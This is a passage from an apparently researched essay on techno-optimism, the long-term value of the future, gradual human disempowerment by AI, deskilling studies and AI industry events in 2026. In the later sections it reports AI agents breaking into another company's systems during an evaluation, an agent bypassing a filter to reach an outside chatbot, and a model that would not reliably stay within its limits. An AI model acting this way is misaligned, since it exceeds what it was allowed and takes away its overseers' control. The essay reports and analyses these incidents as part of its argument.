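The pine needle example raises a bigger problem for Bostrom's artificial purposes. In a world with perfect medicine, a friend's treatment could depend on counting needles only if somebody withheld it until the counting was done. People could invent smaller stakes, such as a prize, which would be enough for a game. For serious stakes, they would have to risk something valuable that could have been kept safe.

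Lekka-Kowalik adds that people sometimes wish for evil things, so a world that granted every wish would first have to correct their wishes. If engineers replaced a woman's moral beliefs or stopped her tongue before she could insult someone, they would be making her choices for her. But a utopia could refuse to grant some wishes, as laws already do, and leave her free to want what she likes.

### What Andreessen and Amodei promise

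Danaher and Bostrom assume technical success for the sake of argument, while some people who finance or build the technology promise it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares it with statements from two groups more worried about AI, and quotes his belief that "everything good is downstream of growth". Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused. He expects free markets to spread the benefits, and sees regulation and pessimism as the main obstacles.

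Andreessen denies that he is a utopian. He says he holds Sowell's constrained vision, because he accepts that people are selfish and trusts markets and machines.

Taken strictly, his main claim is only that every material problem has a possible technical solution, not that anyone will find it, pay for it or use it in time. Doctors have had a very cheap treatment for dehydration from diarrhoea since the 1970s, yet diarrhoea still kills hundreds of thousands of young children every year.

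Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was more specific in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is cleverer than Nobel prizewinners in most fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Slow experiments, scarce data and human obstruction would delay its effects, but he still expected it to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

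| Claim | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Andreessen: technology can solve any material problem | A claim about what is possible |
| Andreessen: growth will bring abundance | A forecast, provided that governments do not hold markets back |
| Amodei: AI will help defeat most diseases within five to ten years | A forecast that starts when the AI exists and assumes no catastrophe |
| Amodei: poor countries will share quickly in the gains | A hope that depends on deliberate effort |
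| Amodei: AI will strengthen democracy and peace | Conditional on what democracies do, since he saw no reason to expect it by default |

If such AI did arrive in 2026, the period covered by Amodei's medical forecast would not end until the 2030s. He agreed with Danaher that an activity does not become pointless just because a machine does it better, and he expected people to find meaning mostly in their relationships with one another. He admitted he did not know how an economy would work once machines could do everything.

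Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He found a wide range of views, but the most common pattern among the enthusiasts combined utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable. The two are hard to reconcile, because a writer who urges people to build and to resist regulation must think that people's choices can change the outcome.

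### Four paths into the distant future

Amodei looked about a decade beyond the arrival of the machines he described, while Baum and colleagues considered what might become of civilisation over millions or even trillions of years. They sorted the possibilities into four types of trajectory: *status quo*, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is; *catastrophe*, in which one or more disasters seriously harm it; *technological transformation*, in which a radical breakthrough sets it on a different course; and *astronomical*, in which it spreads beyond the Earth. One future can belong to several types, since a breakthrough could lead to a disaster or to settlements in space. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last, if only because the Sun and the planet will change.

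They avoid saying which trajectory is best, and leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabeled, because some moral theories value the total amount of well-being and others the average or the condition of the worst off. They add that people killed some 68 billion farm animals for food in 2012, and that anyone who counts animal suffering may think the present world already does more harm than good. Someone who thinks so would see a long continuation of the status quo as a disaster.

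Their definition of "human civilization" includes any civilisation that descends from present people, even one that robots run. This lets them study the distant future without constantly asking who is still human. Under this definition, a graph could rise steadily while the last humans died out, an outcome Cohen and Frick would count as a loss.

### Why the best futures may be hard to reach

In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) distinguishes *surviving*, or avoiding a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value, from *flourishing*, or how good the future will be if people avoid such a catastrophe. He thinks most people concerned with the long term pay too little attention to flourishing.

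Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a world could avoid every obvious disaster and still miss most of what it might have achieved. They measure futures against a *best feasible future*, one that goes better than 99.99 per cent of cases. A *eutopia* has at least 90 per cent of the value of that future, and a *mostly-great* future has at least half. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, wars have stopped and nature has recovered.

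Such a world could still go badly wrong without its inhabitants noticing. They might own billions of conscious computer programs and treat them as tools. If only experience matters, they might waste resources on achievements that make nobody feel better, and if achievement matters, they might fill the world with machines built to feel bliss. They might wrongly settle other galaxies or wrongly leave them empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers. They point out that slavery seemed acceptable to most people in many past societies, and that no choice on these matters is safe on every reasonable moral view.

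People could even change their own wishes until they were content with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "tragically mediocre circumstances". Grossarth and Grunwald would not call this a tragedy of technology, because none of these people would experience a loss. Only an outsider who knew what they had missed could call it a tragedy.

How much such a world misses depends largely on whether value has a ceiling. If twice as many good lives are always twice as good, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves almost none of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If there is a ceiling on the good that humanity can add, one happy solar system might come close to it. But if suffering counts separately, one solar system's worth of misery could halve the value of a civilisation spanning all those galaxies. The remaining option, subtracting the bad from the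 good before applying the ceiling, makes eutopia easier to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill find its consequences strange, though, because a million galaxies of misery, a million of happiness and one more happy solar system would count as a mostly-great future.

The view that value has no ceiling also has strange consequences. It implies that a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. If strange consequences count against a theory, they do not clearly favour the theories that make eutopia hard to reach.

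The percentages can also mislead. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value is not necessarily barren and might be our own world with all the harm removed.

### Whether value multiplies

Moorhouse and MacAskill support their case with a simple model. They give each of several features of a future, such as happiness, freedom and variety, a random score between 0 and 1, then multiply the scores to get the future's value. The table compares multiplying the scores with averaging them, using five features.

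| Future | Scores multiplied | Scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all futures | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Better than 75% of futures | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| Better than 99.9% of futures | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The result depends mostly on how the scores are combined. If they are multiplied, the mean future has about a fifteenth of the value of the one-in-a-thousand future, whereas if they are averaged, it has more than half, and mostly-great futures are common.

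The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because multiplying two negative scores would give a positive score to a future that is bad in both respects.

The same post notes that hundreds of features would make the expected value of the future absurdly small. With a hundred, it would be less than one part in 10³⁰. Anyone can produce such a result by dividing features more finely, for instance by scoring joy, calm and freedom from pain separately instead of happiness once.

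The model also treats the scores as independent, though a society that thinks carefully about conscious programs will probably think carefully about animals too. If all five scores always rose and fell together, the mean would be about 0.17, more than five times as high.

Moorhouse and MacAskill appeal to individual lives, suggesting that a life with everything except freedom from chronic pain may be closer to a typical life than to the best one. Yet the accident victims in Brickman's study rated their happiness less than a quarter below the comparison group's, so one grave misfortune need not ruin a life. Multiplication may still be right for consciousness, as it seemed to be in Yudkowsky's examples, but consciousness is only one feature among several.

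### Agreement and trade

A small target is not necessarily hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet engineers build aeroplanes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, examines whether future people would aim at the best future.

People might all come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about. But Forethought considers present agreement weak evidence for this, because people agree on wanting things like health and money, which help with almost any goal. A hedonist and someone who values the satisfaction of desires both want to cure malaria today, but with unlimited power they would build very different worlds.

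The argument does not depend on whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may be so strange that people who learn them refuse to act on them. If they don't, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same detailed conclusions. Wealth may not make people generous enough either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away about $50 billion.

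Trade is more promising because it does not require people to agree about values. People who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way, and a minority who want as many happy lives as possible could take the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might also create beings who have both.

Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose. It also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over his share, and if people carry out even a few such threats, the damage could outweigh much of the good. Trade also can't help if a few people seize all the power and none of them holds the right view. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that trade matters only if some people have both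 the right values and enough power to bargain, which may be unlikely.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. The figure is a judgement based on many uncertain considerations, not the result of a calculation.

### Survival against quality

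MacAskill compares the two aims using rounded versions of his estimates. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 per cent of the best feasible value, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best.

| Change | Calculation | Expected value | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% | 0 |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 × 0.1 | 10% | 2 |
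| The value achieved doubles | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% | 8 |
| The best feasible value becomes certain after survival | 0.8 × 1 | 80% | 72 |

Raising the value achieved from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best possible would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. But someone with easygoing values, who thinks a surviving civilisation would achieve 90 per cent of the best, should put survival first, because making it certain adds 18 points while perfecting the future adds only 8.

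The table shows the size of the possible gains but not how easily anyone could achieve them. Suppose a research programme could either raise the chance of survival by five percentage points or raise the value achieved by half a point. The first would add 0.5 points of expected value and the second 0.4, so improving survival would be the better choice even on MacAskill's figures. He thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns what people can actually change, and he claims only that the two aims deserve roughly similar priority.

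The calculation also leaves out duties to people alive now, which MacAskill accepts as a separate reason to prevent catastrophes. Jonas would have objected to measuring value with gambles. By that measure, a guaranteed future worth 10 per cent of the best is no better than a one in ten chance of the best and a nine in ten chance of extinction, and Jonas thought nobody had the right to make such a bet on behalf of everyone else.

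## Gradual loss of human skills and influence, 2025 to 2026

MacAskill considers survival and the quality of the future separately, but people might survive in comfort and still lose nearly all their influence over it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a war, a coup or a power-seeking AI. Companies, governments and audiences would only have to keep choosing whatever works better or costs less, as they do now.

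Their argument makes six claims.

1. People live within large systems such as the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep the systems serving them in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence simply because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
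3. If machines supply the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, machines will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so lost influence in one leads to losses in the others.
6. If the losses continue together, people will eventually be unable to command resources or affect events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

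The second claim matters most. When people want coffee, their spending draws land, ships and workers into supplying it, and they have money to spend largely because employers need them. Rulers have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar limit, since a creed that stopped its followers from working or eating would disappear along with them. Nobody designed these protections, so people may not notice them weakening.

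The fifth claim explains why people might fail to use one system to repair another. If wages collapse, voters can ask the state to tax the machines and support them, but they will depend on the state when it needs them least. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, taxing income from AI and requiring human approval for important decisions. They accept that a country or company that adopted such limits alone would probably fall behind. Butler's manufacturers were under the same pressure. The outcome would be a second-order tragedy if people experienced it as a loss.

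### A treasury that no longer needs workers

Suppose a country earns 100 units a year, 60 in wages and 40 in profits and rents, and taxes all income at 30 per cent. Its schools and clinics cost 5 units, and without them wages would be a third lower. Machines then triple the country's income, but wages fall to 6 units.

| | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 6 |
| Profits and rents | 40 | 294 |
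| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Cost of schools and clinics | 5 | 5 |
| Tax lost if the state closes them | 6 | 0.6 |
| Effect of closing them on the budget | −1 | +4.4 |

A government that cared only about money would keep the schools and clinics open at first, then close them once the machines removed the financial motive for keeping them. But their cost also falls from a sixth of the budget to an eighteenth, so a government that wanted to keep them could do so far more easily than before. The decision would then depend on votes, law and conscience.

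Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country with "rentier" states, which live on oil or other natural resources and depend little on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI soon, while they still need their citizens' support. The tax would fall on tokens, the fragments of text that companies count to meter the use of their models. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers there have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear than poverty is.

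Norway also grew rich on oil, but it remained a democracy with generous public services. It already had free elections and independent courts when companies found the oil in 1969. One country proves little, but the comparison suggests that institutions can outlast the financial need for them if they exist before the wealth arrives.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Some optimists deny that people will run out of paid work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Andreessen's example of the tractor, which eliminated many farm jobs while economic growth created others. But the argument is about machines that could also do the new jobs, which a tractor cannot. The paper also notes that Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expect demand for human labour to disappear eventually.

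Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts the premise but disputes the conclusion. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people who earn no wages can still own companies, land and computers. If machines earn no wages either, all income goes to human owners, who can have machines invest it for them. If machines do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to end up with a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power even though machines are *aligned* (they reliably do what people intend) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned machines.

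This would not comfort most people, because the poorer half of American households owns only about 1 per cent of the shares held by households, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth. Owning property is also less secure than being able to work. A woman who loses her savings can live on her wages, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing. Both pensions and shares are worth something only while the state enforces the owner's rights. Davidson replies that property already depends on the state, which is true, but today the state also depends on the owners and their employees.

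*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry that AI will disempower humans partly by noting that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But people may keep these powers formally and still lose them in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes formal authority from effective influence, and counts a loss as permanent only when people no longer have any realistic way to reverse it. By this test, ordinary delegation is harmless, as when a city lets software time its traffic lights and can go back to the old timings next week. But a ministry whose benefit rules only the software understands may have no officials left who could run the system without it.

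The British monarchy shows how formal power can become empty, and why this may not happen quietly. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not set the rates or decide how the government spends the money. Earlier kings resisted losing this power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country. If the comparison holds, a transfer of power to machines would involve open conflict. But the monarch's right to refuse a law faded without another war. No monarch has used it since 1708, and using it today would cause a constitutional crisis.

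Davidson's best objection is that if engineers have solved alignment, presidents and company heads can ask truthful and very intelligent machines whether they are about to lose control. He thinks these leaders could agree on a remedy, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI. He adds that the loss would be slow enough for people to respond, and that handing decisions to wiser and kinder machines might be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

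A government would have to decide whom such a machine serves. If a ministry's AI serves the ministry as an institution, the minister may end up signing whatever it drafts. If it serves the president personally, he gains a power over officials that no elected president has had. Good advice can also fail to resolve conflicting interests. Alexander's fish farmers knew why their lake was dirty, but each still gained by switching off his filter. Davidson replies that a handful of leaders who deal with one another repeatedly can sustain cooperation more easily than a thousand fish farmers, and he is probably right. But their cooperation would protect the leaders first, and everyone else only if the leaders chose to extend that protection.

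Davidson also thinks people will keep control of culture if they keep their money, because machines will have to make what human customers want. But Davidson treats those wants as fixed. A child who grows up with stories written by machines will learn what to want from them, just as readers in earlier centuries learned from novels. Customers can still choose, however. And if good writing becomes very cheap, even a poorly funded group could produce stories as gripping as those of its richer opponents.

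Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that writers on gradual disempowerment describe a society that slides towards disaster, with each change reinforcing the next and nothing pushing back. He expects people to organise, form opposing movements and adopt AI at different speeds in different countries. He also thinks there could be a "social singularity", in which the expectation of very powerful AI disrupts society before the AI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank when its customers rush to withdraw their money.

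Jedlička is right that the path is unlikely to be smooth, but he does not show that the resistance would win. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If machines could do the strikers' jobs, a strike would save the employer money, so people would have to resist while employers still needed them.

### Skills lost and skills gained

People can also lose influence by becoming less able to do things for themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn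 into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after it (145 of 648).

A fall of six points could mean that some patients went home with growths the same doctors would have noticed a few months earlier. But the researchers did not assign the software at random, and differences between patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. The study also covers only a few months, so it cannot show whether the skill would have recovered.

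Randomized experiments give better evidence about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice sessions than students without one, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. A second chatbot, which gave hints but withheld the answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and students who had used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

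Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Developers with an AI assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code, although keener learners may have asked more questions.

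Writing with a chatbot can also leave people with little memory of what they wrote. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. Recordings also showed weaker connections between regions of the chatbot users' brains as they wrote. People doing less of the work would be expected to show less brain activity, and the study did not establish any lasting harm, although newspapers took the weaker connections as a sign of damage.

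For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 people who use AI at work about 936 tasks they had used it for. The more people trusted the AI with a task, the less critical thinking they said they had done. These are the workers' own reports, and some workers may have sensibly saved their effort on tasks that needed little thought, such as wording a lunch invitation.

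Other people have become more skilled. Benjamin Lira and colleagues reported in *Learning not Cheating* (2025) that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone, despite putting in less effort. Even people who had only looked at an AI-written letter improved more than those who practised alone. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players for *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). The players' decisions had improved little for decades but became markedly better after a machine beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The players studied the machines' games before playing their own.

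In these studies, people tended to learn when AI gave them an example, a hint or an opponent, and to learn less when it did the task for them. Companies can therefore influence how much people learn by how they design their products, though a student who wants to finish her homework may prefer a version that teaches her less.

People can also stop needing a skill. Few people can still shoe a horse, and most people are no worse off for it. Losing a skill is a problem when the machine fails or when people need the skill to check its work. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellite navigation worked better, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam the signals. Endoscopists likewise need to recognise adenomas that the software misses. A skill can also be part of what makes a life good, which is why the chemist's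 loss of achievement in Danaher's example would matter even if the machine never failed.

### How people defer to chatbots

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave tested whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong. They gave people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, and a chatbot they had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot that is nearly always right will therefore do better on average, but get some problems wrong that she would have solved alone.

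*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which two of Kulveit's co-authors helped to write, studies deference in ordinary use, across 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. Some users, for instance, asked Claude to write a message to their partner and apparently sent it word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and had become more frequent over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these harms.

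At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 severe cases daily. The researchers used software to classify the conversations and could seldom see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Some of them worked for Anthropic. The ratings are a particular worry because a company that trains its chatbot to please users may unintentionally make the problem worse.

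*Who's in Charge?* links these private conversations to the larger loss of influence. Before machines compete with people directly, people working with AI will compete with people working alone. If those using AI work faster, they can win the business even if they let it make choices they would not have made themselves, and more of the economy's work will then depart from what people value. The trials of chatbots and loneliness had already found that people can grow more attached to a chatbot without being better off.

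### A proof that nobody has read

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If correct, it shows that the speed of a fluid obeying these equations can become infinite in a finite time. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, writes that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The text is 166 pages long and comes with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When Gamburd wrote, shortly after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof.

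Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, regards this as a threat to the Enlightenment. Mathematics had shown Enlightenment thinkers that anyone with enough patience could check a truth without trusting a priest or a king. He does not object to computers as such. In 1976 a computer checked nearly two thousand cases for the proof that four colours are enough for any map, but people had devised the strategy and understood it. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with machine help, could also explain what they had done. Buckmaster gave Terence Tao the main ideas in a half-hour telephone call.

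Gamburd fears that machines will soon write proofs so long and strange that nobody could follow them in a lifetime. Their training rewards any proof that passes the checker, whether or not it is clear. He also expects mathematicians to keep their work secret, as some did before the Enlightenment, so that companies cannot take it.

Mathematicians lose no understanding when a proof goes unread, and they can still study its 166 pages, where they may find ideas they would never have had. Most people have always taken theorems on trust, but they trusted somebody who understood the theorem. If no human could follow a proof, there would be no such person. Anyone who counts understanding as an objective good should regard that as a loss, even if every theorem were true and useful. A computer can check that the proof supports the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that this is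 the statement they meant to prove. Wiener worried about this gap between a goal and its wording.

### How much AI research machines now lead

AI companies have begun to measure AI's share of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May.

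OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

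The companies reported these figures themselves, and they benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic also used its own models to judge how much Claude had led. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a small independent test with less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

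Even so, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months would be fast if the measure is roughly right. People at Anthropic can still change the aims of the research or stop it, so the rise does not show that they have lost influence. However, they might not stop it if a competitor carried on.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

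In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

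Amodei asked for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Competition had already affected one of Anthropic's own promises. In February it had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, because it feared slowing down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

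President Trump refused to require a slowdown. He promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The pauses count against the strongest form of Ellul's claim that technique leaves people nothing to decide, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue stopped work it wanted to do. But the companies chose when to stop and when to start again, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run. By early October, nobody had secured the coordination Amodei had asked for.

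Each pause by OpenAI also followed an obvious failure, but a slow loss of influence may not produce one. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points without an accident, and they might not have known if nobody had measured it. Governments that want to slow such changes will have to measure skills and influence regularly and decide in advance how large a fall they will accept.

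### Nielsen's conditional optimism

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who once worked on AI, doubted whether he should go on contributing to science. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he looks for a way to benefit from new knowledge while keeping civilisation safe. He most fears "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary training could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows such a recipe today, but he expects people to discover some eventually if research continues under present institutions, and he thinks AI far more capable than humans would make this happen sooner.

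Nielsen argues that discovery need not end in disaster, because whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what people have done beforehand. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous to a country that built an effective shield before its enemies had missiles. People can therefore reduce the danger by developing defences first, even if they cannot prevent a discovery for ever. He allows that some recipes might defeat every possible defence, in which case the only protection would be to stop the research that leads to them, as Joy had proposed.

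His argument also implies limits to what alignment can achieve. An AI that obeys perfectly is as dangerous as the person who gives it orders, so he considers how much power a system confers more important than whether the machine or its owner is in control. Davidson's truthful AI advisers would serve a doomsday cult as faithfully as a parliament, unless their makers had trained them to refuse.

Nielsen admits that his belief in future recipes for ruin is partly an intuition, and that people with different training do not share it. He thinks it is hard to make a stronger case, because any danger a person can describe in detail needs no superhuman intelligence to find, and because a convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster. If governments and companies took the right precautions and nothing happened, many people would conclude that the danger had never been real.

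OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra was a small attempt to put defence first. The company judged that the model had reached its "critical" level of ability in computer attacks, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to those abilities. Such a restriction can give defenders time to repair their systems before another company releases an equally capable model without it.
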